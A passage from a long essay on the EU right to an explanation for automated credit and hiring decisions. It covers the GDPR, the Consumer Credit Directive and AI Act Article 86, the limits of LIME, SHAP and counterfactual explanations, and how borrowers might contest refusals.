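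A fine this large may persuade other companies to involve people in such decisions again. It does little for the drivers, who lost income while suspended and waited about six years for a finding. The fine was for unlawful automation and poor general information, and the Dutch authority did not find that Uber had given any particular driver a bad explanation.

*The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) reviews cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU, and groups the disputes by whether they concern the scope of the right, the content of the explanation, or the balance with other interests. The Uber case concerned scope, while Dun & Bradstreet concerned both content and balancing. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines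 in April on what an explanation should contain, when the organisation should give it and how it should present it.

### Newer rights for borrowers and under the AI Act

Under two newer laws, the right to an explanation does not depend on whether a decision was solely automated. Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers lenders' assessments of whether consumers can repay. Article 86 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services.

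| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights |
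| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the decision, which can be a credit bureau | The lender | The deployer |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The role of the system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Further rights | Human intervention, stating one's view, contesting the decision | Stating one's view, a review of the assessment and the decision | None in Article 86 itself |
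| Exceptions | An authority or court may limit access to protect trade secrets or other people's data | Loans outside the Directive, such as mortgages | Critical infrastructure; exceptions in EU or national law; cases where other EU law already gives the right |

Suppose a loan officer looks at a borrower's score, reads her application and refuses the loan. Under the GDPR the borrower may have no right to an explanation, because a person made the decision and may not have drawn strongly on the score. Under the Directive she has that right, because the assessment only has to involve automated processing. The lender must also review its decision if she asks. The Directive puts the duty to explain on the lender, which may have bought the score without knowing how the bureau calculated it. Under SCHUFA, she can also ask the bureau for an explanation if lenders draw strongly on the score.

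A loan applicant would gain little from Article 86 of the AI Act. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, and the Consumer Credit Directive does so for most consumer loans. Article 86 should matter more to a job applicant rejected by a recruiter after software ranked her near the bottom. Specialists disagree about how much it adds. *Right to explanation*, a legal blog post, finds no significant difference between its scope and the GDPR's, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, considers its practical significance limited. *Déjà vu?* concludes that it gives people complementary protection. The wording of Article 86 supports that conclusion because it covers decisions a deployer bases on a system's output, even if the deployer doesn't leave the decision to the system.

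Article 86 entitles the job applicant to learn what part the ranking played and the main elements of the decision, but not to have the decision reviewed. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) finds structural weaknesses in the article's enforceability. Metikoš is more hopeful. The Court of Justice had not yet interpreted Article 86 when he wrote, and he thought the Court could still read it as requiring models simple enough to explain reliably.

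The AI Act as adopted in 2024 makes Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone most of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the systems Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in a different chapter and would keep its August 2026 date under the proposal. But the postponed chapter includes the rule that defines which systems are high-risk, so a deployer could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until that rule applies.

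The same package proposed replacing the right in GDPR Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which organisations may make them. It would also have let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal had not changed the law by mid-October 2026, when Rijo still described Article 22 with its original restriction and exceptions. Britain has already moved in the direction the Commission wanted, and since February 2026 its version of the GDPR has permitted significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data.

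## What explanation methods reveal about a predictive model

Some lenders must give applicants reasons but use a model too complex to read, such as one that combines hundreds of decision trees. They usually run a post-hoc explanation method and pass on its output. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search. All three give local explanations, and a lender can use them without knowing how the model works internally.

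### LIME

A simple formula may closely approximate a model's behaviour for applicants similar to a given one, even if the model is too irregular to summarise as a whole. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on this idea in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain why a bank refused a borrower, the program generates thousands of variants of her application and runs them through the bank's model. It then fits a linear formula to the results, using only a few features and giving more weight to the variants closest to her application. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. A negative coefficient for debt means that the model tends to give applicants like her lower scores when they owe more.

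In symbols, LIME picks the formula $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the bank's model and $x$ is the borrower's application. The first term measures how badly $g$ reproduces the model's scores for the variants, with weights $\pi_x$ that shrink as a variant gets further from $x$. The second term penalises complicated formulas.

LIME can expose faults that are not apparent from a model's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The model classified 94 per cent of unseen messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

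The method fails when the model's scores vary sharply even among close variants, because no linear formula will fit them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating how well the formula fits and showing the estimate to the user. If a lender sends a borrower a list of reasons without this estimate, the borrower cannot tell whether the formula fits well.

### SHAP and a lender with two tests

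Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which divides a score among the features using Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they are a way to share the proceeds of a joint project among its members. SHAP starts from a baseline, the model's average output across a population. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected output. The order can matter, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The share of feature $i$ is

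$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $S$ is a set that SHAP has already revealed. The value $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the population. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

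Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive method of assigning shares to features meets three conditions. The shares and the baseline must add up to the actual score, an absent feature must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Exact calculation is slow because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature (20 features give more than a million), so software usually estimates the shares.

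Suppose a lender approves only applicants who pass both an income test and a debt test. Half of applicants pass each test, and the two results are independent, so the lender approves a quarter of applicants. The output is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The applicant in this example fails both tests.

| What SHAP has revealed about her | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 |
| She fails the income test | 0 |
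| She fails the debt test | 0 |
| She fails both | 0 |

If SHAP reveals her income first, the average drops from 0.25 to 0 and her debt then changes nothing. If it reveals her debt first, the debt accounts for the whole drop. Averaging the two orders gives each feature −0.125. These shares add up to −0.25, the gap between her result and the baseline, and meet all of Lundberg and Lee's conditions. Yet the lender would still refuse her if she only raised her income enough to pass that test, or only paid off her debt.

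Another applicant passes the income test and fails only the debt test. The same calculation assigns +0.125 to his income and −0.375 to his debt. Debt has a negative share for both applicants, but only the second applicant would get the loan by paying off his debt.

LIME can produce a third result. If the first applicant falls well short on both tests and LIME samples only close variants of her application, the lender refuses every variant. The fitted formula is therefore flat, with a weight of zero for both features. This is accurate for applications close to hers but doesn't explain why she was refused.

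### Counterfactuals as the nearest approved application

A counterfactual explanation answers the question that SHAP left open. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* treats it as a search for the nearest point with a different result. For an application $x$ and a desired output $y'$, a program looks for the alternative $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

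The first term is large when the model's output for $x'$ is far from the desired output. The second term, $d$, measures how far $x'$ is from the real application. The program raises $\lambda$ step by step until the model's output is close enough to the desired output.

Suppose a lender's income test requires at least €30,000 a year and its debt test allows at most €10,000. An applicant who earns €26,000 and owes €14,000 fails both. The closest application that would be approved has an income of €30,000 and a debt of €10,000, so the lender could write that it would have approved her with €4,000 more income and €4,000 less debt. She would learn that she has to change both, but not that the lender applies two separate tests.

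There may be more than one good answer. Suppose the lender waives the debt test for anyone earning at least €40,000. The applicant could then also qualify by earning €14,000 more and keeping her debt. If every euro counts equally, the first route is nearer because it requires only €8,000 of changes. If the program counts a euro of debt repayment as three times as hard as a euro of extra income, the first route totals 16,000 and the second 14,000, so the second is nearer. The lender's model doesn't determine which weighting is right. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends offering several different counterfactuals in many cases, since a single one might mention only facts the person can't change.

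A counterfactual is also weak evidence about discrimination. If it changes the applicant's race, the decision depended on race, but race may have mattered even if the counterfactual changes only other attributes, because more than one set of changes can lead to approval.

### How often the methods disagree

In the two-test example, LIME and SHAP gave different numbers for the same refusal, and practitioners regularly run into such conflicts. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

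Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One model used seven features to predict the risk category that COMPAS, an American program, gives criminal defendants. Ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked the features in partly reversed order for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with twenty features. It was stronger still on news text, where in most comparisons fewer than a tenth of the top words had the same rank under both methods. On images, however, LIME and SHAP ranked regions almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. The results for tabular data matter most here because a credit file is a table with many columns.

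LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because LIME describes how the model behaves close to an applicant, while SHAP compares her with a population. But a borrower who receives a list of factors isn't told which method produced it, and the lender may not have a good reason for choosing that method. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who had encountered such disagreements how they settled them. Seven relied on personal rules such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear way to settle them, and two proposed measuring which explanation fitted the model better. The group is small, but the answers don't suggest an accepted professional standard.

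*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also describes how developers can adjust, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. Reducing the disagreement would spare a lender from giving conflicting explanations, but it wouldn't show that the explanations are right, since two methods can agree and still give an applicant the same false impression.

### Lenders with a reason to mislead

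Developers debugging a model want to know what it does, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer an explanation that nobody can use against it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc methods leave such a bank too much freedom, because it can choose the method, the settings, the model and the comparison population, and defend each choice as reasonable.

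Changing only the comparison population can change SHAP's attributions. If the lender with two tests compared the applicant only with other rejected applicants, the baseline would be zero and SHAP would give both her income and her debt a share of zero.

Two models can make nearly the same decisions and still get different explanations. Bordt and colleagues trained two types of model on a diabetes dataset. The models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. On the German loan data, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for every applicant, so a bank could pick whichever was hardest to dispute. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision.

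An explanation may depend little on whether the model has learned anything. In an example from breast cancer data, SHAP's output for a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy looked much like its output for the same classifier trained on random labels.

A bank can also deceive the explanation method deliberately. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial applications, many of them unlike any a real person would submit. Bordt and colleagues point out that a company can change how its model treats such cases without affecting real customers. It could apply a biased rule to real applicants and a harmless one to the artificial cases, and the explanation would largely reflect the harmless rule. Slack and others demonstrated attacks on LIME and SHAP in 2020, and Krishna and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the methods can make an unfair model look fair.

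Bordt and colleagues advise that if an outside examiner can query the model, she should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups on data she has chosen. This is good advice for a regulator, but a borrower usually can't query the model and so still depends on what the bank tells her.

Bordt and colleagues also claim that a complicated model's decision has no unique true reason. That claim is too broad to excuse lenders in general. The lender that applies two tests can give a complete and true answer ("we require both, and you met neither"), even though SHAP doesn't produce it.

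### What an honest explanation can rule out

Explanations can fail even if the lender does its best. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to features add up to the difference between the result and the baseline. It is linear if each feature's share depends only on that feature's own contribution when the model's features contribute separately.

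"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" frames the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses, such as whether more income would raise or lower an applicant's score. It proves that if the model can be flexible enough, as neural networks of reasonable size can, no way of reading the shares SHAP assigns to features is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Those shares depend on how the model scores the people in the baseline, who may be very different from the applicant. SHAP can therefore give her identical shares for two models that respond in opposite ways to a change in her income. A positive share doesn't guarantee that more of the feature would raise her score, and a zero share doesn't guarantee that the feature is irrelevant.

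This is a worst-case result, because it requires one way of reading the shares to work for every model in a large class. The shares may be more reliable for a particular bank's model. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding on the question first and then querying the model many times. For the lender with two tests, four queries, one for each combination of pass and fail, would reveal the entire rule.

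In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask the broader question of what an explanation lets a borrower rule out about the model that the result alone does not.

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that the bank might be using, as far as she knows. Some of them would give her the result she got, and these form the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Those that would also give her the same explanation form the smaller set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. Now draw a random sample $S$ of other applicants and list every pattern of results that each set of models could produce for them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which the second list is shorter:

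$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

This standard is easy to meet, because an explanation only has to rule out one pattern of results, however unlikely the sample. Common methods still fail it when the bank could be using a model of unlimited complexity.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
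|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how fast the score changes with each feature) | Any differentiable function | A function with a limited gradient that can't change too quickly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor (an if-then rule that usually gives the same result) | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | A tree of any depth |
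| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The proof for SHAP relies on the flexibility of a deep tree. Its final branches, or leaves, can be so narrow that each holds one sampled applicant and almost nobody else, so one can change the tree to give each sampled applicant any result. The borrower's SHAP shares depend only on the overall average result and on the results for applications that match hers exactly in at least one feature. With continuous data, random applicants almost never match her exactly in any feature, and the tree can keep the average fixed. The sampled applicants' results can therefore change while her explanation stays the same, so she learns nothing about their results from it.

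A limit on depth removes this freedom. A tree with a depth of two has at most four leaves and so at most four different outputs. The borrower's score uses one leaf, which leaves three for fitting other applicants. If she also receives a counterfactual, it uses another leaf and leaves two. The counterfactual therefore rules out some patterns that the tree could otherwise have fit.

Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results still hold for someone who collects any finite number of explanations, although for anchors the proof assumes that the rules don't overlap. A consumer group that pooled SHAP explanations from thousands of borrowers would therefore face the same difficulty as one borrower, unless it knew something about the model's complexity.

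If a lender guarantees that €4,000 more income and €4,000 less debt is the nearest counterfactual, meaning the smallest change that would have led to approval, the applicant knows that any smaller change would have failed. She still doesn't know whether €5,000 more income would also work, since a complicated model could approve her at one income and refuse her at a slightly higher one. In practice, programs search for a close counterfactual but don't guarantee that it is the closest, so she can't be sure even that a smaller change would have failed.

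The two sets of theorems seem to conflict over gradients because they concern different distances from the borrower's data. Bilodeau and colleagues find gradients more dependable than SHAP for very small changes. Günther and colleagues judge explanations by what they reveal about other applicants, all of whom are some distance away. A gradient can be exactly right at the borrower's point and still not constrain what the model does for any other applicant.

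Günther and colleagues restrict their results to tabular data and leave text and language models for later work. They also count a model as excluded only if the explanation makes it impossible, so the theorems don't cover a borrower who reasonably thinks some models are much less likely than others. Explanations may still be useful for debugging, where a developer can easily check whether a guess is wrong.

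Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that could reproduce it. An explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. This limit is less of a problem for a single borrower, because Rao also shows that a local explanation can be far simpler than the model and still accurate in the region it covers.

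### A ranking against the AI Act

Companies still have to pick a method, and *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) ranks the options. It rates ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as including only features that mattered, staying stable under small changes, resisting manipulation and being short. It then weights the ratings by how strongly each part of the AI Act calls for the property, and excludes methods that don't fit a requirement, such as those that explain only individual predictions where the Act requires a description of the whole system.

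| Provision | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86: explaining a decision to the person affected | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13 and 14: informing deployers and supporting human oversight | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | Partial dependence plots, 0.65 |
| Article 11: technical documentation | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | Partial dependence plots, 0.70 |

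RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to help extract if-then rules from a model. A partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes with one feature. Under Article 86, LIME scores only 0.40 by the same formula, the lowest of any method admitted. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, scores 0.67 and loses points because it can produce different ones each time it runs.

These scores are judgements. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then revised all of them after reading the literature. The ranking held when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but the ratings themselves are a bigger source of uncertainty. SHAP leads under Article 86 largely because it gets full marks for identifying exactly the features that mattered. That mark is defensible in the two-test example, where SHAP does identify both features, but the applicant still can't tell from its output that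 she has to fix both. SHAP's high rank shows only that it compares well with the other nine methods, and a regulator could still find it inadequate.

### Readable models and fuller explanations

The ranking leaves out interpretable models, which people can read directly. Some researchers consider them the better solution. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged companies to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Günther and colleagues quote her as saying that post-hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". With an interpretable model, the bank doesn't need a second method to approximate the model, so there is no approximation that could diverge from it.

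The results of Krishna and colleagues, who were studying something else, offer mixed evidence at most for the usual objection that complex models predict better. On the COMPAS data, logistic regression (a simple formula that weights each feature) matched their neural network at 84 per cent accuracy and slightly beat two models made of many trees. On the German loan data, it reached 74 per cent, while the three complex models reached 75, 70 and 69. Both datasets are small, and the German test covered only 200 applicants, so one percentage point is two people. A bank with millions of records might gain more from a complex model, but it ought to show that gain before using accuracy to justify worse explanations.

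Readable rules can still make no sense, as with the scorecard from around 1980. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this with a provider who wanted to mislead.

In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose shifting effort from explaining systems to having experts verify their outputs. They reason that if an explanation captured a black-box model completely, the model would no longer be a black box, so any post-hoc explanation must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument is less convincing for local explanations, which don't have to capture the whole model. Verification also leaves some questions unanswered. It could show that a bank's model predicts defaults well, but a rejected applicant would still not know why the bank refused her.

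A bank that keeps its complex model can make its explanations more informative by also publishing facts about the model. Günther and colleagues suggest facts about its complexity or stability. The bank could limit the depth of its decision trees and disclose the limit, or guarantee that a counterfactual still works if a borrower's income turns out to be €1,000 higher or lower than stated. The original two-test lender could also give a rule without exceptions, such as "we refuse everyone who earns less than €30,000", which would be informative even if the rest of its model were very complicated. Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as a minimum, since an informative explanation may still not contain what a particular person needs. Borrowers can't check such a guarantee themselves, so its value depends on an auditor or regulator with access to the model.

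## Whether an explanation helps a person change or contest a decision

An explanation that is useless for recourse, where a borrower accepts the bank's decision, can still help with contestation, where she disputes it. For example, a bank might tell her in a refusal letter that it would have approved the loan if she were 50 or younger. She can't become younger, but a lawyer might build a discrimination claim on the letter. Łukasz Górski uses this example in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* and contrasts age with something she can control, cancelling a credit card.

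### Acting on the advice

Many inputs, such as the length of a credit history, fall between these two. When a program searches for counterfactuals, someone has to tell it which changes are difficult and which are impossible.

Even an input that a person can easily change may be the wrong one to recommend. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens applicants for software engineering jobs with a model. The model has learned that qualified people often have a master's degree or are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company could advise a rejected applicant to get the degree or to post code more often. The degree would teach her something, but GitHub activity is only a sign of skill, and some tools generate it automatically. If many applicants follow the advice to post more, activity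 stops predicting skill. Once the company retrains its model, activity no longer improves an applicant's score, and the company rejects people who followed its advice.

The degree is a cause of being qualified, and the activity is an effect. A search for the nearest counterfactual does not account for this difference. König and two co-authors had earlier proposed improvement-focused recourse as an alternative. It recommends the easiest action likely to make the person actually qualified.

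König and colleagues compared the approaches in five simulated settings and in a model of college admissions fitted to real data. In the admissions model, retraining cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactual advice by nearly 80 per cent. In all the settings, retraining made no difference to people who had followed improvement-focused advice. The researchers had set the effort each change required so that changing the effect was always more attractive than changing the cause. The results therefore show what happens when advice targets the wrong input, but not how often real advice does so.

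Advice to change a cause can fail too. In one example from König and colleagues, half of all applicants have a degree, and 55 per cent of those are qualified. The model accepts any group in which at least half are qualified, so it accepts everyone with a degree. Among people without one, it rejects the 55 per cent who have no GitHub activity, none of whom is qualified. These people also tend to be less able to work independently, which the model can't observe. If they all get degrees, only about 18 per cent of them become qualified. When these new degree holders make up a fifth of the training data, the qualified share of all degree holders drops to about 43 per cent. The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree, including people who already had one. They prove that this can't happen under certain assumptions, for instance in linear models where hidden influences add to the visible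 ones.

They advise organisations to recommend only changes that improve a person's real qualifications, but admit that full knowledge of causes is rare. A bank could avoid part of the problem by promising to approve applicants who follow its advice within, for example, a year, even if its model changes. It would then bear the cost if the advice had made some borrowers look safer than they were.

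### What it means for a decision to be wrong

For contestation, someone first has to define a wrong decision. Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König do this in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* by holding the bank to its own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Its decision is normatively correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. The bank can't know this in advance, so it accepts some risk and sets a threshold. Its decision is epistemically correct if it follows from that threshold and the applicant's true probability of repaying, given the kinds of facts the bank considers. In symbols, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

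$$d^*=y,\qquad d(x)=\mathbf{1}[p(x)>\tau],\qquad \hat d(\tilde x)=\mathbf{1}[\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau]$$

Here $d^*$ is the normatively correct decision, and $y$ is 1 if she would repay. The epistemically correct decision $d$ depends on her true data $x$, the true probability $p$ and the threshold $\tau$. The bank's actual decision $\hat d$ uses the model's estimate $\hat p$ and the data on file, $\tilde x$.

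Suppose a bank lends to anyone with more than an 80 per cent chance of repaying, and its model gives an applicant 76 per cent. The refusal is epistemically wrong if 85 per cent of people with her true data repay, but epistemically correct if 76 per cent is accurate, even if she would have repaid.

Here, "normatively correct" means correct by the bank's own standard, not morally right. Freiesleben and colleagues chose that standard because most disputes end in negotiation, where a bank can't easily disown its policy. The framework therefore doesn't cover borrowers who object to the policy itself, such as a rule that penalises their postcode. It distinguishes four claims that a borrower might try to establish, from strongest to weakest.

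| Level | What it means for the borrower | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank misjudged whether she would repay | Facts the bank overlooked |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank's decision doesn't follow from her true data and its threshold | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The bank decides wrongly about some applicant similar to her | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
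| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some applicant similar to her | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could challenge decisions by comparing explanations with their own intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues found that their decision tree for the German loan data refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight. Most people would take this as proof that the refusal was a mistake.

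If such similar applications deserve the same result, the tree's decision on one of them is wrong. But the wrong decision could be the approval of the larger loan, in which case both should be refused.

A conflict with LIME proves even less. Suppose each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals her true probability of repaying, and the bank approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. The bank's model is badly wrong, because its estimate rises to 1 as the score reaches 0.5, then falls back towards 0 as the score rises further. It gives an applicant with a score of 0.6 an estimate of 0.8, and LIME correctly reports that a higher score would lower it. A higher score should raise the estimate, but the bank is still right to approve her and everyone whose score is within 0.1 of hers.

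The argument fits anchors less well. Suppose an anchor shows that the bank refuses everyone with a long loan term and a low current-account balance, while the borrower believes that large savings should be enough for approval. If she is right and has large savings, the refusal is wrong, and she could see that without the anchor. In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample, the person's rule of thumb covers applicants similar to her but not the person herself.

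Nearly every model makes some mistakes, so a bank has little reason to reverse a refusal because its model made a mistake about a similar applicant. Such a mistake is more useful to an auditor, who is also responsible for how the model treats those similar applicants.

### Three grounds for reversal

The applicant with an estimate of 76 per cent has better options. One is to ask what equally good models would have decided. Training involves choices that the data don't settle, such as the random numbers used to start it. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models and 40 of them would approve her. If she ought to get the loan, 60 models are wrong about her, and if she ought not to, 40 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least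 a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her. In general,

$$\Pr(\hat d\neq d)\;\ge\;\min\{\Pr(\hat d=1),\,\Pr(\hat d=0)\}$$

This assumes that her data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used. The bound never exceeds 50 per cent, and it doesn't show which answer is right. Most of the models still produce a refusal. The disagreement is therefore a good reason to review her application again, but a weaker reason to grant the loan. Agreement wouldn't prove the bank right, because all 100 models could share a fault. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to tell applicants how much the models disagree. They also want banks to sample the models at random and without regard to the applicant's data, so that a bank can't pick models that agree.

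She has a stronger case if the bank's data are wrong. Suppose her file includes a court judgment against someone else with the same name, and removing it raises the estimate to 84 per cent, high enough for approval. The bank could then defend the refusal only by questioning the model it relies on. To show that the error changed the result, she needs to see her file and to run the model on a few alternative inputs, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access. This would let her go further than she could by disputing a credit report. If the estimate rose only to 78 per cent, the bank could correct the file and still refuse her.

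The bank's file may also be accurate but incomplete. Suppose she has just signed a permanent employment contract and the model has no field for it. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that ideal decisions based on more evidence produce, on average, no more normatively incorrect results than decisions based on less. The proof requires the bank to lend whenever the probability of repayment is above 50 per cent. If the threshold is 80 per cent, extra evidence can add more wrongful refusals than it prevents bad loans, although it can't make the bank worse off if the threshold reflects how much each mistake costs. Applicants will also send only facts that help them. The bank has no model of how the contract affects her chance of repaying, so she has to persuade a loan officer, who has to allow for what she may have left out.

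Providing this evidence costs money, and what-if access might expose a company's model. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't support contestation, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision. They also argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to this evidence. The right to express one's view would cover overlooked facts, and under Recital 71 organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. Citing the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, they argue that what-if access and disagreement between models could count as explanations, because an explanation can be any evidence that helps a person understand how the organisation reached its decision. On this view, the weaknesses of LIME don't count against the right to explanation itself. But the Court of Justice let companies choose the form of an explanation, so a borrower could struggle to insist on what-if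 access.

### Whether explanation is the right remedy

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale point out that data protection law gives rights to individuals, whereas algorithms typically cause harm by how they classify groups. A borrower with a perfect explanation of her own refusal still can't see that the bank turns down most people from her district. Edwards and Veale reviewed well-known cases of algorithmic harm and concluded that the GDPR's explanation rights would often have helped little. They prefer duties that apply before anyone complains, such as impact assessments, and reviews of whole systems by regulators and campaign groups.

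In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) consider meaningful information about a model more feasible than many people think. They worry instead about the illusion of a right mentioned earlier, which they call a "transparency fallacy". The Dutch fine against Uber fits the route they prefer, since a human rights group complained and a regulator investigated.

The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban expect more from individual challenges. In a passage quoted in *The explanation dialogues*, they describe the right to contest as a way to correct errors, change unjust outcomes and make decisions more consistent. A successful challenge could then help people who never complained, if the organisation fixes the cause as well as the individual case. Individual challenges and regulatory reviews also catch different errors. For example, a regulator comparing approval rates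 won't notice that one borrower's file contains a stranger's court judgment.

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) raise a broader objection, based on why the law asks for reasons. They identify four functions of giving reasons: it improves decisions, helps people challenge them, acknowledges the people involved as autonomous, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. Much of this depends on the pressure that giving reasons puts on a human being. An official who must write down her reasons works more slowly and avoids decisions she couldn't defend. A model isn't under that pressure, and a post-hoc explanation comes too late to improve the result. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also argue that outputs such as SHAP charts give clues to experts but are too vague and technical for a layperson to base a challenge on, and they doubt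 that a machine's explanation can acknowledge anyone's autonomy.

*Lost in Translation* (Wasserman-Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2024) argues that explanations are too effective at giving decisions authority, because a convincing explanation makes people accept a decision whether or not it is right. The paper urges regulators to reconsider the right to explanation altogether.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues underrate the pressure that explanation requirements put on the people who set up the model. Staff at the bank choose its inputs and threshold, and they may drop an input that they would be embarrassed to name in a letter. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues concede that there might be some such effect but expect it to be weak. Kaminski and Urban take the opposite view on challenging decisions, which they think people can't do meaningfully without an explanation. Vredenburgh's broad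 idea of explanation helps here too, since a borrower can use a copy of her file without understanding a SHAP chart.

Górski wants to keep the right but have it deliver a justification of the decision rather than an account of how it was reached. People expect a judge to give the facts, the applicable rules and an argument that connects them, not to describe her mental processes. A Polish judge who relies on an expert can't just write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard. Its letter should set out the facts and the relevant legal and contractual terms, and explain how they justify the refusal. He reads the Consumer Credit Directive as requiring this, because its required explanation covers the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic.

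*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) also ties transparency to justification but is less hopeful about the law. It argues that explanation rights are reassuring but misleading, because counterfactuals and similar methods can't turn a statistical inference into a legitimate reason.

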